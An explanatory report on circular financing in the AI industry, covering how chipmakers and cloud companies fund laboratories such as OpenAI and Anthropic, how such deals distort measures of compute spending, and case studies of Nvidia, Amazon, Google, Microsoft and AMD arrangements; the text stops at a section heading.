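# Circular financing deals and the mismeasurement of AI compute spending

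## Who pays whom for AI computing

In circular financing, a supplier, or a party that the supplier backs, funds a customer that uses the funding to buy from that supplier. In the AI industry, the suppliers are mostly chipmakers and cloud companies, and the customers are laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models. The funding may be a share purchase, a loan, prepaid computing time or a guarantee on a lease. Such deals make it harder for investors, forecasters and lawmakers to tell how much AI companies spend on computing, and how much of that they would spend without the sellers' help. Judging either amount requires some understanding of who ordinarily pays whom.

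### The chain of payment

AI models run on specialised chips, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Most laboratories own few of these chips and rent the rest from others, and the rent passes through several companies.

| Party | What it sells | What it owes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor or lender | Money, in return for shares or interest | Any instalments it has promised | The value of its holdings |
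| Laboratory | Use of its models | Rent, minimum purchases, interest | Revenue and profit or loss, in full only if it sells shares to the public |
| Cloud company | Computing time | Payment for chips, buildings and power | Revenue, capital expenditure, signed future sales |
| Data-centre landlord | Buildings with power and cooling | Construction loans | Rent and signed leases |
| Chipmaker | Chips and the systems around them | Payment for factory capacity and parts | Revenue and supply commitments |
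| Chip factory | Manufacturing | Payment for machines and materials | Revenue and capital expenditure |

The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips and are usually in debt. One company can play several roles. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains its own models and owns shares in Anthropic.

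Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling new shares in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and it spends about half of each dollar raised this way on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, computing cost it $5.6 billion (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026) out of $10.6 billion in operating expenses (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's proportions look similar. Close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, though those figures come from a journalist's reporting and Anthropic's come from a regulatory filing.

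So about 53 cents reaches a cloud company. Anthropic's main ones are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google telling investors that about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres. At that split, the cloud company spends 34 of the 53 cents on hardware and 19 on buildings, which it may own or rent. If Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, receives the 34 cents, it keeps most of them, because its products cost roughly a quarter of their sale price to make. About nine cents go to the firms that make the chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and to the suppliers of memory and other parts.

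This calculation is rough because it mixes proportions from three companies, leaves out the cloud company's profit, and puts the laboratory's payment first, although cloud companies usually buy the chips before any laboratory pays to use them. But it shows how adding up companies' revenues can overstate spending. The cloud company reports 53 cents of revenue, the chipmaker 34, and the factory and its peers nine. These add up to 96 cents, but the laboratory spent 53.

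Computing suppliers also pay AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Forlini notes that all three are also customers for its models. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025.

AI laboratories commit to buying computing years ahead, while their customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treats this mismatch as a threat to Anthropic's margins if demand slows. Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the chipmaker's November filing.

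### Four accounting distinctions

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last, such as chips and buildings. Companies spread this cost over later years when calculating profit, but count running costs such as electricity immediately. If a cloud company buys a server for $300,000 and expects it to last six years, the life Google generally assumes, it pays $300,000 now but subtracts only $50,000 a year from profit. If the server also uses $20,000 of electricity a year, the yearly charge is $70,000. Heavy building therefore reduces cash long before it has much effect on profit. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), but the company still expected an operating profit for the holiday quarter.

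Revenue can also differ from the cash a seller receives. A seller normally counts revenue when it delivers, even if the customer hasn't paid yet. A chipmaker that ships $1 million of servers in the last week of July and gives the buyer sixty days to pay has $1 million of July revenue but no July cash from the sale. In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) booked $96.2 billion of revenue but generated $24.1 billion of net cash from operations. Much of the gap was the ordinary cost of making the products, running the company and paying tax, but $22.3 billion of it was a rise in unpaid customer bills. Bunched shipments at the end of a quarter or easier payment terms can cause such a rise, and the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

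Anthropic never has to repay the $81.3 billion, because buyers of shares own part of the company, but it must repay loans with interest. Broadcom, a chip designer, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent chips, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). With interest added once a year, a $100 loan at that rate grows to about $154 in five years. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. When the company's value rises, its convertible notes become more valuable and it may have to record a loss, though it has paid out no cash. Such losses are the main reason Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $23.3 billion while its operating loss was $567 million.

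A laboratory that leases chips at $10 million a year for five years commits to paying $50 million, but it may pay nothing on the day it signs, and under US accounting rules the debt appears on its balance sheet only when the lease starts. Meanwhile, the signed lease can help someone else borrow money. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the laboratory to a store chain that signs a long lease before the mall is built, allowing the developer to use the lease to get a construction loan from a bank.

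### Units of computing

To train a model, chips process enormous amounts of data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody uses the model. Inference costs grow with use, while training costs don't depend on how many people use the model.

AI computing is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. A hypothetical 90-day training run on 10,000 chips would take 21.6 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $43.2 million. If the finished model needed one chip for three seconds per answer, each answer would cost about a sixth of a cent, and the laboratory would have to serve some 26 billion answers before running the model had cost as much as training it.

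A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. If every chip in the imaginary run sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, each performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, and the whole run uses about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the price of the chips.

Companies usually give the size of a whole data centre in terms of power. A gigawatt is one billion watts. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site can power 500,000 chips, enough for fifty runs like the one above at once. A gigawatt figure describes how much a site could power, but not how many chips are installed, how new they are or whether they are in use.

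### The scale in late 2026

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, roughly double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Hyperscale buyers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales. The other $47.5 billion came from a group that includes neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to that group had nearly tripled in a year.

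Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, by Fitzgerald's tally of their guidance. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion.

The laboratories' revenue is much smaller. Anthropic had $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year before. OpenAI had $10 billion, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing one unnamed person. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer pays a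 cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method gives $100 of revenue and the second gives $80. This may account for some of Anthropic's lead, but the published totals don't show how much.

Together the two laboratories took in $27 billion in a quarter when four big builders spent over $210 billion. Not all of the gap is excess, because Google and Meta run their own AI products in these buildings, cloud companies serve many customers besides the laboratories, and much of what the builders bought will last for years. But current revenue from AI models is plainly too small to pay for the construction.

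### Four measures, four answers

People generally measure how much goes into AI computing by revenue, cost, commitments or the physical quantity of compute. These measures can differ widely even for one company over one period. In the first half of 2026, by Global Data Center Hub's reading of the filing, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and computing costs of $8.9 billion. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment because it rents nearly everything, while the leases it had signed but not yet started grew by about $271 billion. All of these figures are correct, but Anthropic's spending can look small or very large depending on which one a writer chooses.

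Spending figures alone don't show how much computing a company bought, because prices vary. A million dollars buys 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour but only 250,000 at $4. Anthropic told investors that computing bought on short-term commitments currently costs "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, so a rise in its costs may reflect more computing or only higher prices.

The choice of measure matters because forecasts and laws depend on it. Forecasters often use signed commitments to project demand for chips and electricity. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have combined a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP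 with a training cost above $100 million at market prices. The hypothetical run described above, which uses 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $43.2 million, is well over the European threshold but under both thresholds in the vetoed bill. If the price of a GPU-hour rose from $2 to $5, the same run would use the same amount of computation but cost $108 million, which is above the bill's cost threshold.

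## What makes a deal circular

Google owns shares in Anthropic and also rents computers to it, so some of the money Google invested comes back as rent. Many people would call that circular, but it is less clear how much of the money has to come back for a deal to count as circular. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described such deals in 2026, but their descriptions don't cover quite the same contracts.

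### Official descriptions

In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, the US Federal Reserve uses "circular financing" for deals in which large companies both support smaller AI companies' loans and buy their shares. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the report, chipmakers often guarantee the collateral value of their chips, which helps AI companies borrow to buy them. The hyperscalers and chip designers that support such loans usually buy shares in the borrowers too. The Fed warns that these large companies could lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

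In circular deals, equity and debt flow between AI firms in exchange for commitments of future revenue, according to an IMF blog post (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The money goes to financially weaker firms, which commit to buying chips or services (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) gives a similar example, in which a chipmaker or hyperscaler takes a stake in an AI lab, which then commits to long-term purchases (summarized in Quartz, 2026).

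If a chipmaker buys shares in a laboratory and receives a five-year order from it, the deal fits the IMF and BIS descriptions even without a loan guarantee. If a chipmaker guarantees a cloud company's loan but owns none of its shares, the deal meets only half of the Fed's description. Both deals are circular under the broader definition, in which a supplier funds a customer that uses the funding to buy from the supplier. A guarantee counts as funding if the customer couldn't have gotten the loan without it.

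The definition also has to include purchases through a cloud company, because laboratories rent most of their chips. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg account of one such loop, in which Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle for data centres, and Oracle was buying Nvidia chips to put in them. Money from Nvidia could return to Nvidia this way, even though no two companies in the loop simply pay each other.

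It is hard to check whether a customer "uses the funding" to buy from the supplier, because a laboratory pools its investors' money and nobody can say which dollar rented a chip and which paid a salary. Some contracts make the investment conditional on the purchase, which settles the question. Otherwise, it is useful to compare what the customer bought with what it would have bought without the supplier's money, though outsiders can only estimate the latter.

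### Arrangements that look similar

Circular financing is one kind of vendor financing, which is any loan, investment or guarantee by a seller that helps a customer pay for its goods. A machine maker that gives a factory six months to pay also helps its customer, but it hands over no money and expects the factory to pay from its own sales. People tend to call a deal "circular" when the customer couldn't pay from its own sales, or when the seller buys the customer's shares with money the customer never has to repay.

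Round-tripping means sending money out and getting it back only to inflate reported sales. Smith's example is a pair of start-ups that secretly agree to buy advertising on each other's websites. Both report more revenue without gaining any cash, so an investor who looks only at revenue may overvalue them. Smith notes that the secret agreement makes this illegal, but that something a little similar can happen legally by accident. An AI laboratory that spends Nvidia's investment on Nvidia chips differs from the start-ups because it gets chips it can use to train a model.

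Accountants treat two companies as related parties when one controls the other, when the same owner controls both, or when one has significant influence over the other. US accounting rules generally presume significant influence once an investor holds 20% of the votes, and companies must disclose material dealings with related parties. These rules miss many circular deals because a chipmaker with 3% of a laboratory's shares usually does not count as a related party, however much the laboratory buys from it. The rules also cover companies controlled by the same owner, even if neither has ever funded the other.

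A company can also supply itself, as Google does when it trains models on chips it designed. No money leaves the company, so there is no customer to fund.

### Four tests

The source of the customer's money determines whether a deal is circular. How much the circularity matters depends on whether the customer uses the goods, whether the price would hold without the funding, and who bears the loss if the customer fails.

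A laboratory can pay for computing with money from its customers, outside investors or suppliers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its computing costs, so its sales could cover the computing it had used. It therefore seems not to have depended on its suppliers' money for that computing, although its cloud suppliers are also among its customers. Its future computing may depend on suppliers' money, because its commitments under leases it had signed but not started grew by many times its revenue in the same six months.

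Use is easier to observe. A customer that runs its chips day and night for paying users needed them, but if the chips sit in a warehouse or in a building without power, the seller probably wanted the sale more than the buyer wanted the chips. Even so, use is weak evidence of independent demand, because a laboratory can train larger models or run more experiments to fill almost any amount of computing that somebody else pays for.

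Suppose a laboratory buys chips at their list price of $100 million. As part of the same deal, the chipmaker pays $20 million for shares in the laboratory that other investors would value at $12 million. The extra $8 million is a discount on the chips, so the laboratory has really paid $92 million for them. If the shares are worth the full $20 million, there is no discount. The distortion in the price therefore depends on how much the chipmaker overpays for the shares, not on the size of its investment.

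Market prices give a partial check. The premium Anthropic pays for short-term computing suggests that chips are scarce and that other buyers would take them. But suppliers also fund some of those buyers, so the market price isn't fully independent of the funding.

A supplier can lose much more when a customer fails if it also funded that customer. For example, a chipmaker might own $10 billion of a laboratory's shares, guarantee $5 billion of its loans and expect to sell it $20 billion of chips next year, which will cost $5 billion to make. If the laboratory fails and its lenders recover nothing, the chipmaker loses its $10 billion stake and pays $5 billion on the guarantee. If nobody else wants the chips, it also forgoes $15 billion of profit. Its total loss is $30 billion, compared with $15 billion if it had only sold chips to the laboratory.

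The IMF calls this wrong-way risk, meaning that the investment loses value at the same time as the sales that depend on it fall. The chipmaker's loss depends largely on whether it can find other buyers. In a shortage, it could sell the chips elsewhere and would lose only the $15 billion in shares and guarantees. But a laboratory is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and then there may be few other buyers.

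Developers and lenders share the risk with suppliers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that data-centre developers use leases from strong companies to borrow for construction, and that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The trade publication Capacity reports that hyperscalers can often leave such long-term contracts early. If they did, the developer and its lenders would have to find a new tenant or take the loss. The Fed governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that it is "hard to know where risk resides", and that this can make investors sell faster when sentiment changes.

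### The supplier-funded share

The source of the money can be expressed as a number. The supplier-funded share is the supplier's cash and guaranteed credit divided by the customer's purchases from that supplier over the same period:

supplier-funded share = (cash from the supplier + credit it guarantees) ÷ purchases from the supplier

If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory and guarantees $2 billion of its borrowing, and the laboratory buys $20 billion of its chips, the share is 60%. When the guarantee covers only part of a loan, only that part counts toward the share.

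The words "same period" are hard to apply because suppliers often invest early, while customers buy over several years. Suppose the chipmaker gives no guarantee and pays its whole $10 billion in 2026, but the laboratory spreads its purchases over three years.

| Year | Cash from the supplier | Purchases from the supplier | Supplier-funded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 billion | $4 billion | 250% |
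| 2027 | $0 | $6 billion | 0% |
| 2028 | $0 | $10 billion | 0% |
| All three years | $10 billion | $20 billion | 50% |

The yearly figures are not useful on their own, because a critic could cite 2026 and a defender 2027, and both would have the arithmetic right. The three-year figure is better, but in 2026 it depends on purchases that haven't happened yet. If the laboratory cancels its 2028 order, the share turns out to be 100%.

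Guarantees cause another mismatch. A guarantee may last for the whole life of a loan, while purchases occur on particular dates, so including the full amount in every year's figure would count it several times. It makes more sense to count it once, when the customer borrows. Renting adds a further delay: if a cloud company buys chips in 2025 and rents them to a laboratory until 2030, the chipmaker's sale belongs to 2025 and the laboratory's spending to the next five years.

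The IMF's review of 14 deals found about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, against $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. Equity alone equals 21% of the revenue, and equity plus debt equals 68%. This range is rough because the totals don't show how much of the debt suppliers lent or guaranteed, and some of the equity may have come from investors who supply nothing. The deals also date back to 2023, while much of the revenue is still years away.

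Even with matching periods, the share tends to overstate dependence, because it counts every dollar from the supplier as if the laboratory had spent it on that supplier's goods. It understates dependence if the supplier's backing persuaded others to invest, or if the supplier gave help that it didn't disclose. The BIS has complained that companies often disclose the terms of these arrangements poorly.

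### Hard cases

Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a laboratory and other investors put in $39 billion. If the laboratory buys $10 billion of the chipmaker's products that year, the supplier-funded share of those purchases is 10%. The deal is circular by definition, but the chipmaker provided only 2.5% of the new money, and the laboratory could have bought nearly as much without it.

That conclusion depends on who the other investors are. If they are cloud companies that also sell to the laboratory, suppliers as a group may be paying for much of its computing even though each one's stake is small. Even a chipmaker with no stake, and therefore a share of zero, may be selling to a customer that depends on money from the chipmaker's rivals.

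The fibre-capacity swaps of Global Crossing and Qwest, two American telecoms companies, are a much clearer case. Around 2001 they sold each other long-term rights to use their networks, often for similar sums. Suppose two carriers each pay the other $100 million for 20 years of capacity. If each records its whole sale immediately but spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue and $5 million of cost in the first year. This adds $95 million to each carrier's profit that year, though neither has gained any cash.

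Each carrier's money came from the other, and no outside buyer had to agree to the price. The evidence is mixed on whether the carriers had a use for what they bought. Some swaps gave a carrier routes that it lacked, but the industry had already laid far more fibre than it needed. Because the payments cancelled out, neither carrier stood to lose much if the other failed. The loss fell on investors who had trusted the revenue. US securities regulators concluded in 2002 that carriers should not count revenue from such swaps. Qwest paid $250 million in 2004 to settle fraud charges over a wider set of accounting practices, without admitting or denying them.

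A supplier can also help a customer without advancing cash. In a 2025 agreement, the chipmaker AMD offered OpenAI warrants (rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price) as OpenAI bought its chips. Suppose a customer buys $100 million of chips and receives warrants worth $15 million. The supplier-funded share is zero, because the supplier provided no cash or guaranteed credit, but the customer has received a 15% discount. The deal becomes circular if the customer sells the shares, or borrows against them, and uses the money to buy more chips. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares then represents a smaller part of the company.

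Google's training on its own chips does not meet the definition of a circular deal. A company's consolidated accounts leave out sales between its own divisions, so Google can't raise its reported revenue by charging its researchers for computing. Google's shareholders bear the whole loss if the models fail. This spending is harder to measure, though, because no outside buyer has tested the price. When Google rents the same kind of chips to Anthropic, a contract sets the price, but Google also owns part of Anthropic.

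A carmaker's loan to a car buyer is the most awkward case for the definition. If the buyer puts down $4,000 on a $40,000 car and the carmaker lends the rest, the supplier-funded share is 90%, far higher than in the example of the small stake. The loan meets the definition of circular, but hardly anyone would call it that, for good reasons. The buyer drives the car and repays the loan out of wages that usually have nothing to do with the carmaker. Other buyers pay cash or borrow from a bank, which shows what the car is worth. The carmaker also lends to many people, so a few defaults do little harm.

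Even so, some wrong-way risk remains, because car sales and car loan repayments fall in the same recessions. GMAC, the lender that General Motors founded, needed a US government rescue in 2008. A high supplier-funded share doesn't prove that a deal is bad, but it is more dangerous when the customer has little income from outside the supplier and its industry.

### The dispute over the word

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in September 2026 that the company's deals were circular. The denial is hard to defend if it means that Nvidia doesn't fund its customers. Nvidia spent tens of billions of dollars on other companies' shares in 2026, and its planned investments in 2025 included OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose fundraising was tied to Nvidia's chips. The denial is more plausible if it means that these customers would have bought about as many chips anyway, but we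 can't tell whether that is true from Nvidia's share purchases.

The *Financial Times* has correctly presented the deals as old-fashioned vendor financing, but a deal can be both vendor financing and circular. People who prefer the older term usually mean, rightly, that sellers have long helped customers pay without any fraud. Even without fraud, vendor financing can go badly wrong, as it did for the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel around 2001.

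Smith separates two worries that the word "circular" tends to blur together. The first is that the deals inflate revenue and so mislead investors, and Smith asks whether they resemble round-tripping or vendor financing. The second is that they tie the fortunes of AI companies together, so that trouble at one spreads to the rest. A deal can have the second problem without the first. If a supplier openly invests in a laboratory at a fair price and sells it chips that the laboratory uses, it misleads nobody, but it will still lose both its stake and its sales to the laboratory if the laboratory fails.

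The economist Paul Krugman, whom Smith quotes, suspects that some AI revenue is "the same stock of money going in circles". The revenue this can produce is limited, because only part of each dollar returns to the chipmaker. At the rough proportions worked out earlier, a laboratory spends about 34 cents of each dollar it raises on the chipmaker's products. If the chipmaker reinvested all 34 cents in the laboratory, it would get back about 12 cents, then four, and so on, for a total of about 52 cents of revenue from the original dollar. In practice it would get less, because it has to pay its own suppliers. Large and lasting sales therefore need new money from outside the circle. The limit is much higher if a contract obliges the laboratory to spend the investment on chips. If the laboratory spends 90 cents of each dollar on them, the same calculation gives $9 of revenue.

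Some disagreements about circular deals are about words and can be settled by stating a definition, such as how small a stake can be before a deal stops being circular, or whether a discount paid in warrants counts. How many chips the laboratories would buy without their suppliers' help, and how much of their revenue comes from customers with no stake in the industry, are questions of fact. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge", which does not imply that demand is weak.

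Better financial accounts would narrow the disagreement over facts. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish its revenue and computing costs, so outsiders can at least compare them. Outsiders still depend on leaked figures for OpenAI.

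## Shares, warrants and cloud credits exchanged for computing

An equity-for-compute deal combines a transfer of shares, or rights to shares, with a commitment to buy chips or computing time. Usually the supplier buys shares in its customer, an AI laboratory. Sometimes the customer receives shares in the supplier instead, or the supplier provides computing time rather than cash in exchange for its stake. Headlines tend to give a single figure for such a deal, but often only part of the money has reached the laboratory, and the rest depends on targets or is only planned.

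### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a usually non-binding statement of their plans. OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI progressively as each gigawatt came into use (OpenAI, 2025). The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026.

If Nvidia had spread its $100 billion evenly, it would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt. Assuming a gigawatt of Nvidia systems costs $35 billion, that would have covered about 29% of the hardware, and OpenAI, or a cloud company buying on its behalf, would have had to find the other $25 billion. Paying in stages would have limited Nvidia's risk to $10 billion if OpenAI had stopped after the first gigawatt. But it would have done little to get that first gigawatt built, because a builder has to pay for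 chips and power equipment before anyone can switch them on.

The companies never turned the letter into a contract for the full amount. Instead, Nvidia invested $30 billion in the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so Nvidia got about 3.5% of the company. If Nvidia paid the $30 billion all at once, that payment made up about 70% of the $42.4 billion it spent on other companies' shares in the six months to July 2026.

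When OpenAI announced Nvidia's investment, it also said it would use five gigawatts of computing on Nvidia's newest systems, three for inference and two for training. That is $6 billion of investment per gigawatt, compared with $10 billion under the letter. The investment also seems less closely tied to the chips, because Nvidia now owns its shares however much OpenAI builds, whereas under the letter it would have paid only as OpenAI installed its systems. Using the 2025 figure overstates Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

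The price other investors pay in the same round is normally a good check on whether a supplier has overpaid for its shares. That check is weaker here because Amazon, which also sells computing to OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start. With Amazon included, suppliers account for up to two-thirds of the $122 billion round.

### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

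Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. Google had invested or agreed to invest $2.55 billion in Anthropic by January 2025. Alongside these investments, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, according to public reports cited in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. The $4 billion commitment to Amazon excludes anything Anthropic promised after Amazon's second $4 billion investment.

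Amazon's first $4 billion could therefore have covered all of that first commitment, and Google's money could have covered 85% of the commitment to Google. Anthropic couldn't have paid for its computing from its own sales at the time. As late as the first half of 2025, its compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

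Since then, Anthropic's purchases have grown much faster than its suppliers' investments. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the main announcements. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were reached. InterCapital puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon that year at more than $100 billion over ten years.

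| Investor | Known to be paid | Promised, with conditions or no fixed date | Anthropic's purchases agreed alongside | Minimum Anthropic owed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8.0 billion (2023–2025), $5 billion (April 2026) | Up to $20 billion | At least $4 billion, then over $100 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Google | Up to $2.55 billion by January 2025, part of a $26.0 billion share sale in November 2026 | $30 billion | At least $3 billion by January 2025 | $121.3 billion |
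| Microsoft | Part of its $5 billion (February 2026), part of the November sale | Any remainder | $30 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | Part of its $10 billion (February 2026), part of the November sale | Any remainder | None directly, but Azure uses Nvidia chips | None listed |

The minimums in the last column come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). They are take-or-pay commitments, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computing, but it pays only as the cloud companies deliver it.

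The $13 billion that Amazon is known to have paid is about 12% of the $110 billion minimum. If Amazon also paid the other $20 billion, the supplier-funded share would be 30%. Microsoft's $5 billion was 17% of the original $30 billion Azure commitment. Nvidia belongs in the calculation too, because Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to provide the computing. Together, the two companies promised up to $15 billion, or 50% of the commitment.

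These shares are well below those of the early deals, which suggests that Anthropic now depends less on its suppliers' money. The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly less dependent than it is, because its purchases run for up to a decade and it might renegotiate the later years.

Rijo reports from the contracts filed with the prospectus that Google can tie its $30 billion investment to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's further investment depends on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets and the price of the chips. If Anthropic's revenue disappoints, Google may be able to withhold money just when Anthropic needs it, but Anthropic will still owe Google the minimum payments.

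Anthropic can end any of the three cloud contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, and it can end the Microsoft contract for certain tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). It has no right to leave if demand for its models falls. Either side can end Anthropic's contract for computing at SpaceX's Colossus site with 90 days' notice, so InterCapital's valuation of that contract at up to $45 billion is much less certain than Microsoft's $44.9 billion. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to by early November, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

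Anthropic's suppliers bought more of its shares when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of TSMC paid about $26.0 billion in a private sale, at the public price of $83 a share. Public buyers paid $91.6 billion, including for the extra shares sold under the underwriters' option, so suppliers provided about 22% of the new money. Because the suppliers paid the same price as the public, they didn't overpay, and the sale contained no hidden discount on chips. The shares rose on their first day of trading, so the suppliers probably got a bargain.

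Amazon didn't take part in that sale, but it already had the largest disclosed stake among the suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion on September 30, 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. The valuation is uncertain. Amazon valued the convertible notes in its holding at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes on the same day at $130.5 billion. On either valuation, the stake is worth many times what Amazon paid for it. If Anthropic failed, the write-down of Amazon's stake could well exceed its lost profit on sales to Anthropic.

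The investors have little formal control. Most hold Class N shares, which carry no votes but generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon can own no more than 12% of Anthropic and Google no more than 14.99%. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's disclosures about major holders and related parties cover voting shares, so they do not include its largest suppliers.

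The suppliers' filings don't provide the missing information. Of 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships that Cape Fear Advisors traced, only four were named in the filings of both parties. Google's parent company, Alphabet, refers to Anthropic only as "a private company". Someone reading only Alphabet's accounts could see that it had gained from a stake in a private company, but not that the same company had promised to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

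### AMD's warrants to OpenAI and Meta

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy AMD's AI chips, and AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. In the contract, which AMD published with its *Form 8-K* (2025), the companies describe the warrant as an inducement for OpenAI to sign and an incentive to buy a lot of chips.

OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only one gigawatt of AMD chips, although the deal allows for six. The first batch of shares vests, meaning that OpenAI earns the right to them, after AMD delivers that gigawatt. The full 160 million shares vest only if OpenAI buys all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, up to $600 for the last batch, about three times the price when the deal was signed, according to Tom's Hardware.

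After shares vest, OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can claim them. Buying all 160 million would cost $1.6 million, which OpenAI could cover by giving up some of the shares instead of paying cash. At a market price of $200, it would give up 8,000 shares.

OpenAI can sell the shares, which AMD has agreed to register for public sale, and could spend the proceeds on more AMD chips. But it gets the shares only after the chips arrive, so the proceeds can't pay for the first gigawatt. OpenAI, a cloud company or a lender has to pay for that.

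Purchases by approved third parties count toward the targets too. If a cloud company buys AMD chips to rent to OpenAI, the cloud company pays AMD and OpenAI receives the shares. The cloud company's accounts then show the full price of the chips, although AMD has given part of that value to OpenAI.

OpenAI can stop after the first gigawatt and lose only the shares it hasn't yet earned. AMD can cancel those shares early if it ends the supply agreement because of a breach or similar cause, and any still unearned lapse on October 5, 2030.

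#### What the warrant is worth

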